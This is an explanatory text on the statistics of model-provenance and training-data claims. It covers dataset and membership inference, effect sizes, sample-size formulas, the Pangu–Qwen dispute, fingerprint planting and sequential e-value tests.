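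Dataset inference itself fails in a similar way on public benchmarks, standard sets of test questions for language models. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, applied it to OLMo 2, an open model whose developers have disclosed its training data. They used the training portions of two benchmarks, MMLU and DROP, as suspect sets and the test portions as held-out sets. OLMo 2 had trained on neither benchmark, but dataset inference flagged all three sizes of the model as trained on both. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the portions differ in difficulty, style or construction. On matched text from the Pile, the same implementation gave no false positives in 16 tests of unseen text and detected 12 of the 16 cases of real training.

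Randomly dividing the data does not always solve the problem. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* describes an experiment with 1,400 posts by one blogger. The researchers shuffled the posts, divided them into sets and fine-tuned a Pythia model on one set. They then ran dataset inference on a second set, with a third held out. Neither of those two sets was in the model's training data, but every p-value was 0.002 or lower. The researchers explain that each post has its own topic and vocabulary, so the sets still differed slightly, and the difference grew as they took more passages from each post.

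The unit of analysis is probably also a problem. The shuffling made whole posts comparable, but the test counted every passage as a separate observation. Twenty passages from a post about one subject are not twenty independent observations. If the regression is fitted on some of them and tested on others, it can also learn to recognise the subject. Treating each post as one observation would better match how the researchers divided the data, though it would leave far fewer observations.

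### Which innocent models does the rate describe?

In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection about which random process defines the false-positive rate. In their formulation, a developer collects a dataset that includes the disputed text, flips a coin to decide whether to remove it, and trains a model. The false-positive rate is the share of models trained without the text that the test would still flag as trained on it.

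Measuring that share means training many models without the text. This is feasible for small classifiers in a laboratory, but an accuser doesn't know what is in a commercial model's training set and could not afford to retrain the model. Accusers instead check how the one model they have responds to other texts it never saw, which gives the error rate over texts rather than over models.

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the reported false-positive rate is far below the true one. Suppose that models trained without a certain text have a loss (prediction error) on it of either 0 or 1, with equal probability, while their loss on every other unseen text is always 1. The accuser makes an accusation if the loss is below 0.5. This rule makes no mistakes on the other unseen texts, so the accuser reports a false-positive rate of zero. The true rate for the disputed text is one half, because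 half of the models trained without it have a loss of 0 on it.

They also reject drafts as a comparison set. A final version is usually more polished than its drafts, so it might be more predictable even to a model that hasn't trained on it. Publication also changes the rest of the internet. They imagine that J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random from a list, so that "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". Even if a developer removed every excerpt of the books from the training data, the real text would still be more predictable to the model than a version about Leo Osborne, because the model would have trained on reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about Harry Potter. A fair comparison would require rewriting all of that material for the alternative name and retraining the model.

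Comparing text from just before a model's training cut-off with text from just after it avoids much of the difference in age, but Zhang and colleagues expect such a test to have little power. The developer may have collected a source long before the official cut-off, in which case that source's last texts before the cut-off were never in the training data.

The argument is strongest for famous published works. It is weaker for an owner whose data never left the company, because that data has had no influence on the internet. The owner can also set aside a random part of the data before training as a held-out set, which removes the need to search for comparable text later. Zhang and colleagues themselves accept tests in which the accuser deliberately introduced the randomness in advance. But *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference* points out that data creators rarely reserve such a set, and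 that other developers could train on it once it is disclosed.

### Manufacturing a comparison set

If no suitable held-out text exists, the accuser can try to generate it. The method in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference* cuts the author's text into short passages and shuffles them. It fine-tunes a language model on some of the passages and has the model write new endings for the others. It then uses the real endings as the suspect set and the generated endings as the held-out set.

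The quality of the imitation matters a great deal. A small classifier could tell real passages from GPT-4 paraphrases with an AUC of 99.0%, compared with 52.2%, close to chance, for the generated endings.

A second step is meant to remove whatever difference remains. One classifier learns to separate real from generated endings using only the text, and another uses the text plus the suspect model's membership scores. Each gives the probability c that an ending is generated. The test asks whether the average of

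[c_both(generated) − c_both(real)] − [c_text(generated) − c_text(real)]

is above zero, meaning that the membership scores help to separate the two. Without this step, the researchers' test accused innocent and guilty models alike, with p-values below 0.001.

On 16 parts of the Pile, the full method detected training every time at the 0.05 level and made no false accusations. According to the paper's text, all the p-values for unseen data were above 0.1, but its table lists four between 0.06 and 0.09. The 0.1 cut-off from *LLM Dataset Inference* would therefore have produced false accusations in four of the 16 innocent cases.

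A likely reason is that the suspect model's scores can reveal that a passage is machine-written even if the model never trained on the original, while the small text-only classifier may miss the same clues. The calibration works only if that classifier detects every difference between real and generated writing that the scores could reveal. In all four borderline cases, adding the scores raised the AUC by 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points, although the model had not trained on the text.

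Zarzecki and colleagues found that the method also needs a lot of text. With 2,000 documents from each of four parts of the Pile, it was right in only 12 of 32 tests. It missed every case of real training and wrongly indicated training in four tests, all on unseen Hacker News posts. The text-only classifier easily spotted the generated passages, with AUCs of roughly 0.8 to 0.9. When they instead used the original researchers' generated text, which came from a generator trained on nearly all the available data, the method was right in 23 of the 32 tests. There were no false accusations, but the method still missed nine cases of real training, including every such case in two parts of the Pile for which the original paper had reported p-values of 0.002 or lower.

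For image generators, Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, try to make the suspect and comparison images match. They create the comparison images by having a generator paraphrase the suspect ones. The generator is of a different type from the model under test, because a model tends to predict the output of its own type unusually well. Generated pictures also differ from real ones in fine detail, so Łapacz and colleagues pass the suspect images through the generator's autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs them, so that both sets carry similar traces of processing.

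Their method estimates what fraction of the suspect images the developer used for training. For one large model, the average error was 0.058. But they tested only fractions above zero, so they did not evaluate the method on a developer who used none of the images. They leave that case to existing dataset inference tests, which need the real held-out images that their method was designed to do without.

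## What does an effect size say that a p-value does not?

If an innocent model responds differently to an owner's private data than to the comparison set, revealing more examples lowers the p-value but does not increase the difference. The effect size measures that difference, so the owner can compare it with the effect sizes of models known to be innocent, which the p-value alone does not allow.

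### Measures of effect size

Dataset inference uses Δμ, the raw difference between the mean public and private scores, as its effect size. Maini and colleagues describe Δμ as their test's average confidence that a model was stolen. But Δμ is not a probability and can exceed 1. It reached 1.97 for one exact copy.

The units of Δμ come from the regressor that produces the scores. Training pushes the public and private scores apart but sets no target for either. The regressor uses tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. If tanh is the last step, Δμ cannot exceed 2, and every value in the paper's main results is below 2. Where the scores fall in that range depends on how long the owner trains the regressor and how easily it can separate the two groups.

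A raw Δμ from one regressor can't be compared with a raw Δμ from another. On CIFAR10, the "full copy" was the owner's model, and its Δμ was 0.838 with MinGD and 1.823 with Blind Walk. A model extracted through label queries had a Δμ of 1.006 with Blind Walk, which is higher than the full copy's 0.838 with MinGD. Dividing by the full copy's Δμ with the same method gives a fairer comparison. The extracted model has 57% of the full copy's effect with MinGD and 55% with Blind Walk. On CIFAR100, however, the same calculation gives 22% and 5%, so the two methods can still disagree after this adjustment.

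The standardised difference, d, divides the raw difference by the standard deviation of the scores, s:

d = (mean public score − mean private score) / s

With d = 1, the average scores of the public and private examples are one standard deviation apart. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random public example outscores a random private one 76% of the time when d = 1 and 56% of the time when d = 0.2. The gap of 0.134 standard deviations in the linear theory was an effect size of this kind.

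Tests that compare two models directly often use a correlation coefficient, r, which measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together. It is 1 for a perfect match in pattern, 0 for no linear relationship and −1 for exactly opposite patterns. For a fingerprint of secret questions, the natural measure is the match rate, the share of the suspect's answers that agree with the expected ones. In the earlier example, the gap between the suspect's match rate and that of innocent models would shrink from 55 percentage points to 30 if innocent models matched on half of the questions.

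### Any effect can become significant

For two groups of n examples with the same standard deviation, the t statistic from the earlier test is

t = d√(n/2)

If d is fixed and above zero, t grows with the square root of the sample size, so the owner can make the p-value as small as they like by using a larger sample. The table shows this for d = 0.2, a difference so small that the two sets of scores overlap almost completely.

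| Examples in each group | t | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1.41 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 4.47 | 0.000004 |
| 10,000 | 14.14 | about 10⁻⁴⁵ |

A reader who knows only that a p-value is 0.01 can't tell how large the effect is. That p-value could come from a d of about 1.1 with ten examples in each group, 0.33 with 100, or 0.10 with 1,000.

Even at a fixed sample size, a smaller published p-value does not always mean a larger effect. In the CIFAR10 results for Blind Walk, the full copy had a Δμ of 1.823 and a p-value of 10⁻⁴², while the fine-tuned copy had a slightly larger Δμ of 1.839 and a p-value of 10⁻²⁷. Both tests used ten private images and the same regressor. One likely reason for the difference in p-values is that the fine-tuned copy's scores were more spread out. Another is that Maini and colleagues took the harmonic mean of the p-values from 100 repeats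 of each test, and the smallest values dominate that mean. If 99 repeats gave 0.01 and one gave 10⁻⁴⁰, the harmonic mean would be about 10⁻³⁸.

### What ten examples leave uncertain

With small samples, an owner who reports an effect only after a significant result will tend to exaggerate it. With ten examples in each group, a one-sided test at the 0.05 level needs an observed d of at least 0.78 to reach significance. If the true d is 0.3, the test will reach significance only about 16% of the time, and whenever it does, the observed d will be more than two and a half times the true one.

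Maini and colleagues averaged over many random draws of images, which makes their effect sizes steadier than those an owner could get by revealing one set of ten. That owner should give a confidence interval, which is a range of effects compatible with the data. The earlier example had a mean difference of 1.0, a standard deviation of 0.8 in both groups, and a p-value of 0.006. Its 95% confidence interval is

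1.0 ± 2.10 × 0.8 × √(2/10) = 1.0 ± 0.75

or from 0.25 to 1.75. The multiplier 2.10 comes from the t distribution for two groups of ten. As a standardised difference, the estimate is 1.25 and the interval runs from about 0.3 to 2.2. The data rule out zero fairly firmly, but they can't distinguish a faint trace from a very strong one. With 100 examples in each group and the same averages, the raw interval would narrow to between 0.78 and 1.22.

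The "95%" means that if the owner repeatedly drew a new set of examples and calculated an interval from each set, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference for this suspect model. A different innocent model might have a different true difference, and the interval does not account for that.

### Innocent models rarely score zero

The owner should compare the suspect model's effect size with the spread of effect sizes among control models, which are known to be independent. Zero is the right benchmark only if the effect sizes of independent models centre on zero and hardly vary. Szyller and colleagues measured an effect size of 1.14 for an independent model, and the four control results of Maini and colleagues ranged from −1.793 to 0.103. Maini and colleagues used the full copy and the independent model as upper and lower reference points to interpret the other results, but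 they had only one independent model for each combination of dataset and method, which gives no information about the spread.

The controls must also suit the owner's model. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared two open language models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, with known derivatives and with unrelated models. Three of its similarity measures appear below. REEF compares the models' internal representations of the same inputs, "Logits" compares the scores the models give to possible next words, and GhostSpec-corr compares how a summary of the attention weights changes from layer to layer.

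| Measure | Owner's model | Derived models | Two unrelated models |
|---|---|---|---|
| REEF | Llama 2 7B | 0.93 to 1.00 | 0.25, 0.27 |
| REEF | Mistral 7B | 0.85 to 0.89 | 0.75, 0.83 |
| Logits | Llama 2 7B | 0.84 to 1.00 | 0.22, 1.00 |
| Logits | Mistral 7B | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.21, 0.96 |
| GhostSpec-corr | Llama 2 7B | 0.70 to 1.00 | 0.29, 0.34 |
| GhostSpec-corr | Mistral 7B | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.27, 0.43 |

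A REEF score of 0.83 against Llama 2 would be far above the scores of both unrelated models. But against Mistral, the unrelated model Yi 1.5 6B scored 0.83, only 0.02 below the lowest-scoring derivative. Zhang (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Instant Review*, also found REEF scores above 0.8 between early layers of two unrelated models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Zhang suggests that models trained on tens of trillions of tokens (words or word fragments) gradually develop similar representations.

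GhostSpec-corr separates the groups much better, but each row has only two unrelated models, too few to establish how high such models can score. Their scores are enough to show that a REEF cut-off of 0.8 is too low, but not that a higher cut-off would avoid false positives.

### Testing against a minimum effect

A minimum-effect test builds this comparison into the null hypothesis. Instead of a true difference of zero or less, the null hypothesis is a difference no greater than δ, the largest effect that the owner would expect from an innocent model. The test subtracts δ before dividing by the sampling error:

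t = (observed difference − δ) / (s√(2/n))

In the case with ten private examples, the observed difference is 1.0 and the sampling error is 0.36. If controls suggest that innocent models can reach a difference of 0.3, t falls to 1.96 and the p-value rises from 0.006 to 0.033. If they can reach 0.5, t is 1.40 and the p-value is 0.09, so the result is inconclusive at the 0.05 level. Whether the same data from the same suspect support an accusation therefore depends on the controls.

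The advantage of testing against a threshold δ instead of zero is clearest in large samples. If an innocent model has a true difference of 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.8 and 1,000 examples in each group, a test against zero gives a typical t of 5.6 and would almost always lead to a false accusation. A test against δ = 0.3 gives a typical t of −2.8, and a larger sample makes a false accusation even less likely.

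This protection depends on choosing δ well. The owner has to measure the controls with the same regressor and the same examples as the suspect, and fix δ before testing the suspect. If effect sizes vary among innocent models, δ should be near the top of their range, because about half of those models would exceed a δ set at their average.

A high δ also reduces the test's power. In the split-data experiment on CIFAR10, δ would have to be at least 1.14 to protect the innocent model, while the owner's model scored 1.62. The test would then never reliably detect a stolen copy that kept less than about 70% of the full effect, however many examples the owner revealed. If some innocent models show more of the effect than real copies do, no cut-off on this measure can separate the two groups.

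### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

On 30 June 2025 Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a language model with 72 billion parameters. It is a mixture of experts (MoE), meaning that only some parts of the network process each token. According to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025), a group called HonestAGI posted a paper on the code-sharing site GitHub on 4 July, reporting an "extraordinary correlation" between Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B.

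In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) argued that Huawei had made its Pangu model by "upcycling" Qwen, which means enlarging a smaller model into a mixture of experts and training it further. Their method uses the four weight matrices (query, key, value and output) of the attention mechanism, the part of each layer that determines how tokens influence one another. For each matrix, they calculated the standard deviation of its weights in every layer, which gave a list with one number per layer. They then correlated Pangu's list with Qwen's.

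The correlations were 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, averaging 0.927. Qwen 2.5 14B has 48 layers, so each correlation compares only 48 pairs of numbers, though those numbers summarise hundreds of millions of weights or more.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", Reuters reported. The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* adds that the lab said it had trained Pangu from scratch on Huawei's own Ascend chips, and that someone had since deleted the HonestAGI analysis from GitHub. HonestAGI also pointed to a copyright notice in Huawei's code naming the Qwen team, zhangxinyue (2025) noted on the Chinese technology site TMTPost. Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab said it had followed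 the relevant standards when using other open-source code. A leftover notice is evidence of reused code, but a developer can combine reused code with newly trained weights.

### What would have made 0.927 evidence?

A conventional test compares a correlation with zero, using

t = r√((N − 2) / (1 − r²))

where N is the number of pairs. With r = 0.927 and N = 48, t is 16.8 and the p-value is about 10⁻²¹. That looks overwhelming, but a correlation of 0.5 would also be highly significant, with a p-value of about 0.00015, and even 0.3 would give 0.019. Yoon and colleagues compared twelve models and found that most pairs had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. A test against zero would therefore link most of those pairs, including models from different companies. The formula also treats the layers as independent observations. If neighbouring layers tend to have similar values, the true uncertainty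 is larger, and two models whose values both drift upwards with depth will correlate for that reason alone.

Yoon and colleagues argue that 0.927 stands out from the correlations between other pairs of models. They were right to make that comparison, but their comparison group was small and mixed. Twelve models make 66 pairs, but each model appears in eleven of them, so one unusual model affects eleven correlations. Pairs within the Qwen family had correlations from 0.4 to 0.9, which the researchers attribute to natural variation among models that share training infrastructure and methods. If that is correct, similar training can bring two models within 0.03 of the Pangu result without one being derived from the other. If some Qwen models did share weights, those pairs were unsuitable as controls. Treating 0.927 as a single correlation over 48 independent layers gives a 95% confidence interval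 of about 0.87 to 0.96, which includes the 0.9 found within the Qwen family.

The paper's other checks mostly concern power. Yoon and colleagues showed that known derivatives keep nearly the same pattern as their source, including a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had upcycled from a smaller Qwen. We would therefore expect a high correlation if Huawei had upcycled Qwen, but these checks don't show how often independent models reach 0.927. For the feed-forward matrices, another part of each layer, they estimated the variation between independent models from a single pair, both from the Qwen family. They called the probability that Pangu's match arose independently "extremely low", but one pair is not enough to establish that.

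For 0.927 to count as evidence, HonestAGI needed to compare it with results from many pairs of models from different developers with no shared weights. These models should have been similar to Pangu and Qwen in number of layers, training data and training methods, and some should have been mixture-of-experts models. Separately trained models from one series would have been useful as especially hard controls. A result of 0.927 would have been hard to dismiss if dozens of such pairs had all stayed below 0.8, but would have meant little if several had reached 0.9. HonestAGI also needed to choose the statistic before looking at Pangu, because weights can be summarised in many ways and some summaries will match by luck.

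Later work on comparing weights has moved towards such controls. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) separates pairs of independent origin from pairs in the same series and pairs that share a base model, and it cites evidence that the weights of models with the same architecture converge on similar structure. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) calibrates its similarity score against independent models, and in a case study the score correctly identified three related and seven unrelated public models. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) compared 15 models of documented parentage with eight possible parents. The tool found all 13 true relationships and wrongly flagged none of 107 difficult unrelated pairs, though those pairs again reuse a small number of models.

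The stronger evidence about Pangu itself came from Zhang in August 2025. Zhang compared the models' embeddings, the tables that represent each token as a list of numbers, using 101,486 tokens that both models share. Two models that start from separate random weights are unlikely to use the same position in the list for the same purpose, so the rotation that best aligns one table with the other should look random. If one model inherited the other's weights, the rotation should instead pair individual positions.

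Zhang measures this pairing with a number called the trace. For Qwen 2.5 14B, it can be at most 5,120, the length of each list. For Pangu and Qwen it was 3,862, or 75% of the maximum. By Zhang's formula, unrelated models would be very unlikely to reach even 280, about 5% of the maximum. The formula gives Pangu's result a p-value below 10⁻³'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, but Zhang warns that rounding errors could make the true value much larger. The effect size is easier to trust, because no plausible rounding error would reduce the trace from 75% of the maximum to 5%.

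Zhang also tested the most obvious innocent explanation, similar training data. In an experiment with four small models, the method linked those that started from the same random weights, even after training on different data, but did not link those that started from different weights and trained on the same data. It also found no significant relationship within several pairs of large models from different developers. These controls are few, but together with the size of the effect they make shared weights a far better explanation than similar training. The method cannot show which model came first, so Zhang relied on the release dates, which put Pangu Pro MoE about nine months after Qwen 2.5 14B.

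## How many samples must the accuser reveal?

Zhang could compare Pangu with Qwen without exposing any secrets, because both companies had published their weights. An owner who relies on private training data or secret questions has to show some of them to the suspect or a judge. The number they must reveal depends on the effect size, the significance level and the power the owner wants.

### The sample-size formula

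Suppose the owner compares the scores of n private examples with those of n public ones. If the standardised difference is d, the test statistic t has a mean of d√(n/2) and a standard deviation of about 1. For an independent model, t should average zero, so the owner makes an accusation only if t exceeds z₁₋α, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. For α = 0.01, this cut-off is 2.33.

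Let β be the probability of missing a real copy, so that the power is 1 − β. To reach that power, the average of t must lie above the cut-off by a further z₁₋β, which is 1.28 for 90% power. So

d√(n/2) = z₁₋α + z₁₋β

and therefore

n ≈ 2(z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² / d²

The table gives n, the number of private examples to reveal, for 90% power.

| Significance level α | d = 1 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
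| 0.05 | 17 | 69 | 428 |
| 0.01 | 26 | 104 | 651 |
| 0.000001 | 73 | 291 | 1,821 |

The formula gives slightly too few samples when the number is small, because the owner also has to estimate the standard deviation from them. The exact figures for d = 1 are 18, 28 and 79.

Effect size matters more than the significance level. Lowering α from 0.05 to one in a million multiplies the required sample by about four, and so does halving the effect size d. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (2025) uses the same relationship in reverse, measuring how much a model leaks about its training data by the number of samples needed to reject the null hypothesis. If one model needs 100 samples and another needs 1,000, the formula implies that the second has an effect about a third as large.

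The owner only needs to limit how many private examples it reveals, so the test can use more public examples than private ones. With ten public examples for every private one, the owner would need 57 private examples instead of 104 for d = 0.5 and α = 0.01. Even with unlimited public examples, the owner would still need 52, half of 104.

### What ten examples cannot do

Maini and colleagues report that an owner can get a p-value below 0.01 by revealing 40 private images, and often as few as 20. For the copy of the CIFAR100 model extracted from full predictions, access to the suspect model's weights reduced the number from 40 to 20. They claim more generally that fewer than 50 images are enough under most attacks.

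These figures mark the point where a plotted p-value crosses 0.01, so they are not directly comparable with the table. If a typical test only just reaches 0.01, about half of all tests will miss that threshold, so the power is about 50%. Raising the power to 90% takes 2.4 times as many examples, so 20 to 50 images would become 48 to 120.

An owner who reveals only ten images runs a considerable risk of an inconclusive result. With ten examples in each group and d = 1, the test would detect a copy 69% of the time at α = 0.05 and 40% at α = 0.01. With d = 0.5, those figures fall to 28% and 10%.

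Ten examples also limit how small the p-value can be in a permutation test, which assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. The owner pools the ten private and ten public scores and considers every way of labelling ten of the twenty as private. If the model treats both kinds of example alike, every labelling is equally likely. The p-value is the share of labellings that produce a difference at least as large as the observed one.

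Ten private and ten public examples can be labelled in 184,756 ways. The p-value is the share of those labellings that give a result at least as extreme as the real one, and the real labelling is included in the count. The p-value therefore cannot be below 1/184,756, or about 0.000005, even if every private score is lower than every public score. To reach one in a million with groups of equal size, an owner needs at least twelve examples in each. Adding only public examples also lowers the limit, to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ with ten private and 100 public examples.

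Maini and colleagues report a p-value of 10⁻⁴² for a full copy tested with ten images. A p-value that small depends on the t-test's assumption that scores follow a bell curve, even at extremes that twenty scores are far too few to check. With ten examples in each group, a t-test gives 10⁻⁴² only if t is about 800, meaning the two averages are roughly 360 standard deviations apart. The regressor's tanh function could plausibly explain this, since it can push nearly all the scores towards −1 or 1. Some sets of ten would then have almost no spread, and dividing by that spread makes t very large.

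### A hundred tests behind each p-value

Each published p-value is the harmonic mean of 100 repeated tests, a method of combination that Daniel Wilson proposed for p-values that depend on one another. The formula is

100 / (1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/p₁₀₀)

Suppose 90 of the 100 tests give p = 0.05, nine give 0.001 and one gives 0.000001. The reciprocals of these p-values add up to 1,800 + 9,000 + 1,000,000 = 1,010,800, so the harmonic mean is 100 / 1,010,800, or about 0.0001. An owner who revealed only one set of ten images would have a 90% chance of getting p = 0.05.

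The repeats also use many more than ten images. If each repeat draws ten from the full private set of 50,000, the 100 repeats together use about 990 different images. The combined p-value may still be good evidence that a model treats the private images differently, but it does not show what an owner could prove by revealing only ten images.

The paper's appendix does not resolve this because it gives no p-values for single draws. Maini and colleagues calculated confidence intervals by repeating the experiment 40 times, but if each repetition included all 100 tests, the intervals apply to the combined figure. An owner planning a real claim would need the distribution of p-values from single tests, especially the share below α, which is the power.

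### Measured sample sizes for a language model

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) provides sample sizes for a language model. The researchers re-ran the official second stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, which covers 50 billion tokens. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched by source, length and how hard they were for the model to predict, and added one document from each pair, chosen by coin flip, to the training data. Their reference was the developers' own version of the model, trained on the same data in the same order but without the added documents.

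The main results come from 4,832 pairs of documents in which neither document had appeared in earlier training and the model trained once on the chosen one. In 85.4% of these pairs, the chosen document gained more in predictability, relative to the reference model, than its partner did. This gain is weak evidence about any single document. With a cut-off that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, the test caught only 3.8% of those in the training data.

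A claim about a whole collection needs much less evidence. For matched pairs, the effect size is the average difference within a pair divided by the standard deviation of those differences, and the formula becomes n ≈ (z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² / d². The first column of sample sizes below comes from Banaei and colleagues, and the formula gives the other two.

| Reference model | Paired effect size | Pairs for 80% power, α = 0.05 | Pairs for 90% power, α = 0.01 | Pairs for 90% power, α = 0.000001 |
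|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same training without the documents | 0.71 | 13 | 26 | 72 |
| Same recipe, different data order | 0.68 | 14 | 28 | 79 |
| Published model from before this stage | 0.27 | 87 | 179 | 500 |

In a real dispute, the owner would not have the first reference model and could build the second only if the suspect had disclosed the training recipe and data. The third is more realistic when the suspect has published an earlier version of the model. With no reference model, the best score that Banaei and colleagues tested had an AUC of 0.566. If the scores follow bell curves, that corresponds to a d of about 0.24, and an unpaired test would need about 470 documents in each group for 90% power at α = 0.01.

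Banaei and colleagues warn that 13 documents are enough only if the owner also has matched documents that the suspect did not train on. Documents from the research archive arXiv that were never added to the training data still gained 0.042 in average log-likelihood per token, probably because the model had trained on similar papers. Training on a paper itself added only another 0.023. Without matched documents, the owner could mistake the 0.042 gain for evidence that the suspect trained on the owner's documents, and a larger sample would only make that false evidence look stronger.

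The owner can reveal fewer documents if the model was trained on each one repeatedly. For arXiv papers, the paired effect size rose from 0.61 after one exposure to 1.50 after four and 2.21 after eight. Later training weakens the effect. Documents added early in the run kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end, although 89% of the average effect remained after the developers' full post-training recipe. An owner who uses a freshly trained model to choose a sample size may therefore reveal too few documents to detect a copy that has since been trained much further.

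### Queries and samples

A revealed sample is one private example, but testing it can take many queries. Maini and colleagues reported fewer than 300 queries per picture for Blind Walk. At that rate, a test with ten private and ten public pictures would take fewer than 6,000 queries.

More queries cannot fully make up for fewer samples. They give a more precise estimate of each picture's margin, but margins also vary from picture to picture, and only more pictures can average out that variation. Maini and colleagues found that ten walks per picture, instead of 30, were usually enough to reach p = 0.01, which would cut the number of queries by two-thirds. Beyond ten walks, testing a new picture added significantly more information than further walks from one already tested, even when the owner had revealed only 15 pictures.

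Hosted services usually charge for each query. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which covers checks on whether a provider is serving the model it advertises, adds that test prompts should look like ordinary traffic, because a dishonest provider could otherwise detect them and send them to a different model. A provider could fairly easily notice hundreds of noisy versions of one photograph.

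### What disclosure costs

When the owner tests a hosted model, the suspect receives every private example used in a query. Szyller and colleagues see this as a privacy threat, particularly in fields such as healthcare and insurance, where data protection law requires companies to disclose as little as possible. An owner with a dataset of medical scans may be unable to reveal even 50 of them, however much they would strengthen the test.

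Once the accuser discloses the held-out set, a suspect can evade a later test by training on it, as *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) points out. An owner who expects several disputes should therefore divide the set in advance and use a fresh part each time.

Szyller and colleagues suggest oblivious inference, a cryptographic technique that lets the owner query a model without showing the inputs to whoever runs it. However, all parties would have to change their software, including the suspect, who has little reason to cooperate. Giving both the model and the data to a neutral arbitrator would avoid this problem if a court could compel the suspect to hand over the model.

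### Why owners plant thousands of fingerprints

Secret questions are even harder to reuse than private data. Once a question has exposed a copied model, the model's operator can block that question or change the answer. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, conclude that an owner must assume, in the worst case, that each fingerprint (a single question and its expected answer) becomes public after one test.

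Nasery and colleagues note that earlier work planted at most about 100 fingerprints in a model. When they paired ordinary English questions with random answers, planting more than 256 fingerprints made the model significantly worse at other tasks. Questions made of random words do less damage, but an operator can easily filter them out.

Nasery and colleagues use fingerprints made of prompts in ordinary English and answers that are unusual but sensible. To choose an answer, the owner ranks the model's possible next tokens, skips the most likely ones, which together account for 80% of the probability, and picks at random from the next three. For example, a model that would normally answer "German" when asked for Germany's official language might learn to answer "Deutsch". They planted 24,576 of these fingerprints in Llama 3.1 8B without a significant drop in performance. In a model with 8,192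 fingerprints, more than 60% survived further fine-tuning.

The random choice also limits false positives. If the owner picks secretly from k candidates, an independent model has at most a 1/k chance of giving the chosen answer, even if it trained on much the same text as the owner's model. For M fingerprints and a threshold of m matches, Nasery and colleagues derive the bound

false-positive rate ≤ exp(−(2/M)(m − M/k)²)

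With k = 3 and a threshold of 60% matches, the bound is 0.24 for ten fingerprints, 0.014 for 30 and less than one in a million for 100.

A copy that kept exactly 60% of its fingerprints would reach a 60% threshold only about half the time. To detect such a copy with 90% power, the owner would need roughly 50 fingerprints at α = 0.01 and 130 at α = 0.000001, assuming that innocent models match a third of the fingerprints. If each fingerprint can be used only once, a stock of 8,192 would cover about 60 accusations at the stricter level, and a stock of 256 would cover about two.

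This calculation is deliberately cautious, because most innocent models match less than a third of the time. Nasery and colleagues tested six fingerprinted models and 14 others, and found that ten fingerprints were enough for a good balance between detection and false positives.

Owners need still more fingerprints if they license separately marked copies to several companies, because companies that pool their copies can compare answers and suppress any that differ. Nasery and colleagues counter this by planting each fingerprint in a random subset of the copies, so that all the colluding companies have some fingerprints in common. In simulations with 2,048 copies and three colluding companies, an owner with more than 2,048 fingerprints in total, or about 500 per copy, could almost always identify at least one of the colluding companies.

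### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

The false-positive rate rises above α if the owner tries to limit disclosure by revealing a few examples, calculating the p-value, and revealing more only if it is above α. Each new p-value is another chance to accuse an innocent model. Suppose the owner tests ten examples at α = 0.05, then adds another ten if the result is not significant. The false-positive rate rises from 5% to about 8%. It is about 13% with five equal batches and about 17% with ten. If the owner could continue indefinitely, every innocent model would eventually fail the test.

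Sequential tests allow early stopping without this inflation. Many recent ones use e-values, which are never negative and average at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, so a large e-value is unlikely for an innocent model. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains that e-values from successive rounds can be multiplied, unlike p-values. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the running product ever reaches 1/α is at most α, so the owner can check the product after every question and stop once it reaches 1/α.

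The ten secret questions show how this works, with the same match rates as before: 25% for innocent models and 80% for copies. Each match multiplies the wealth by 0.80/0.25 = 3.2, and each mismatch multiplies it by 0.20/0.75 = 0.27. For an innocent model, the average factor is

0.25 × 3.2 + 0.75 × 0.27 = 1

At α = 0.01, the owner stops when the wealth reaches 100. Four matches in a row give 3.2⁴ = 105, so the owner might reveal only four questions. A copy that matches 80% of the time would take between seven and eight questions on average, compared with ten for the fixed test.

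E-values give weaker evidence than the fixed test from the same answers. Eight matches out of ten give a wealth of about 780, which guarantees only that the p-value is below 1/780, or 0.0013, whereas the fixed test gives 0.0004. E-values also don't protect against a wrong null hypothesis. If an innocent model really matches half the time and the owner keeps asking questions, the owner will accuse it more than half the time.

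*Efficient Online LLM Watermark Detection via Rao-Blackwellized E-Processes* (2026) applies these methods to language model watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in generated text. Its detector updates the evidence with each new token and stops when the total reaches 1/α.

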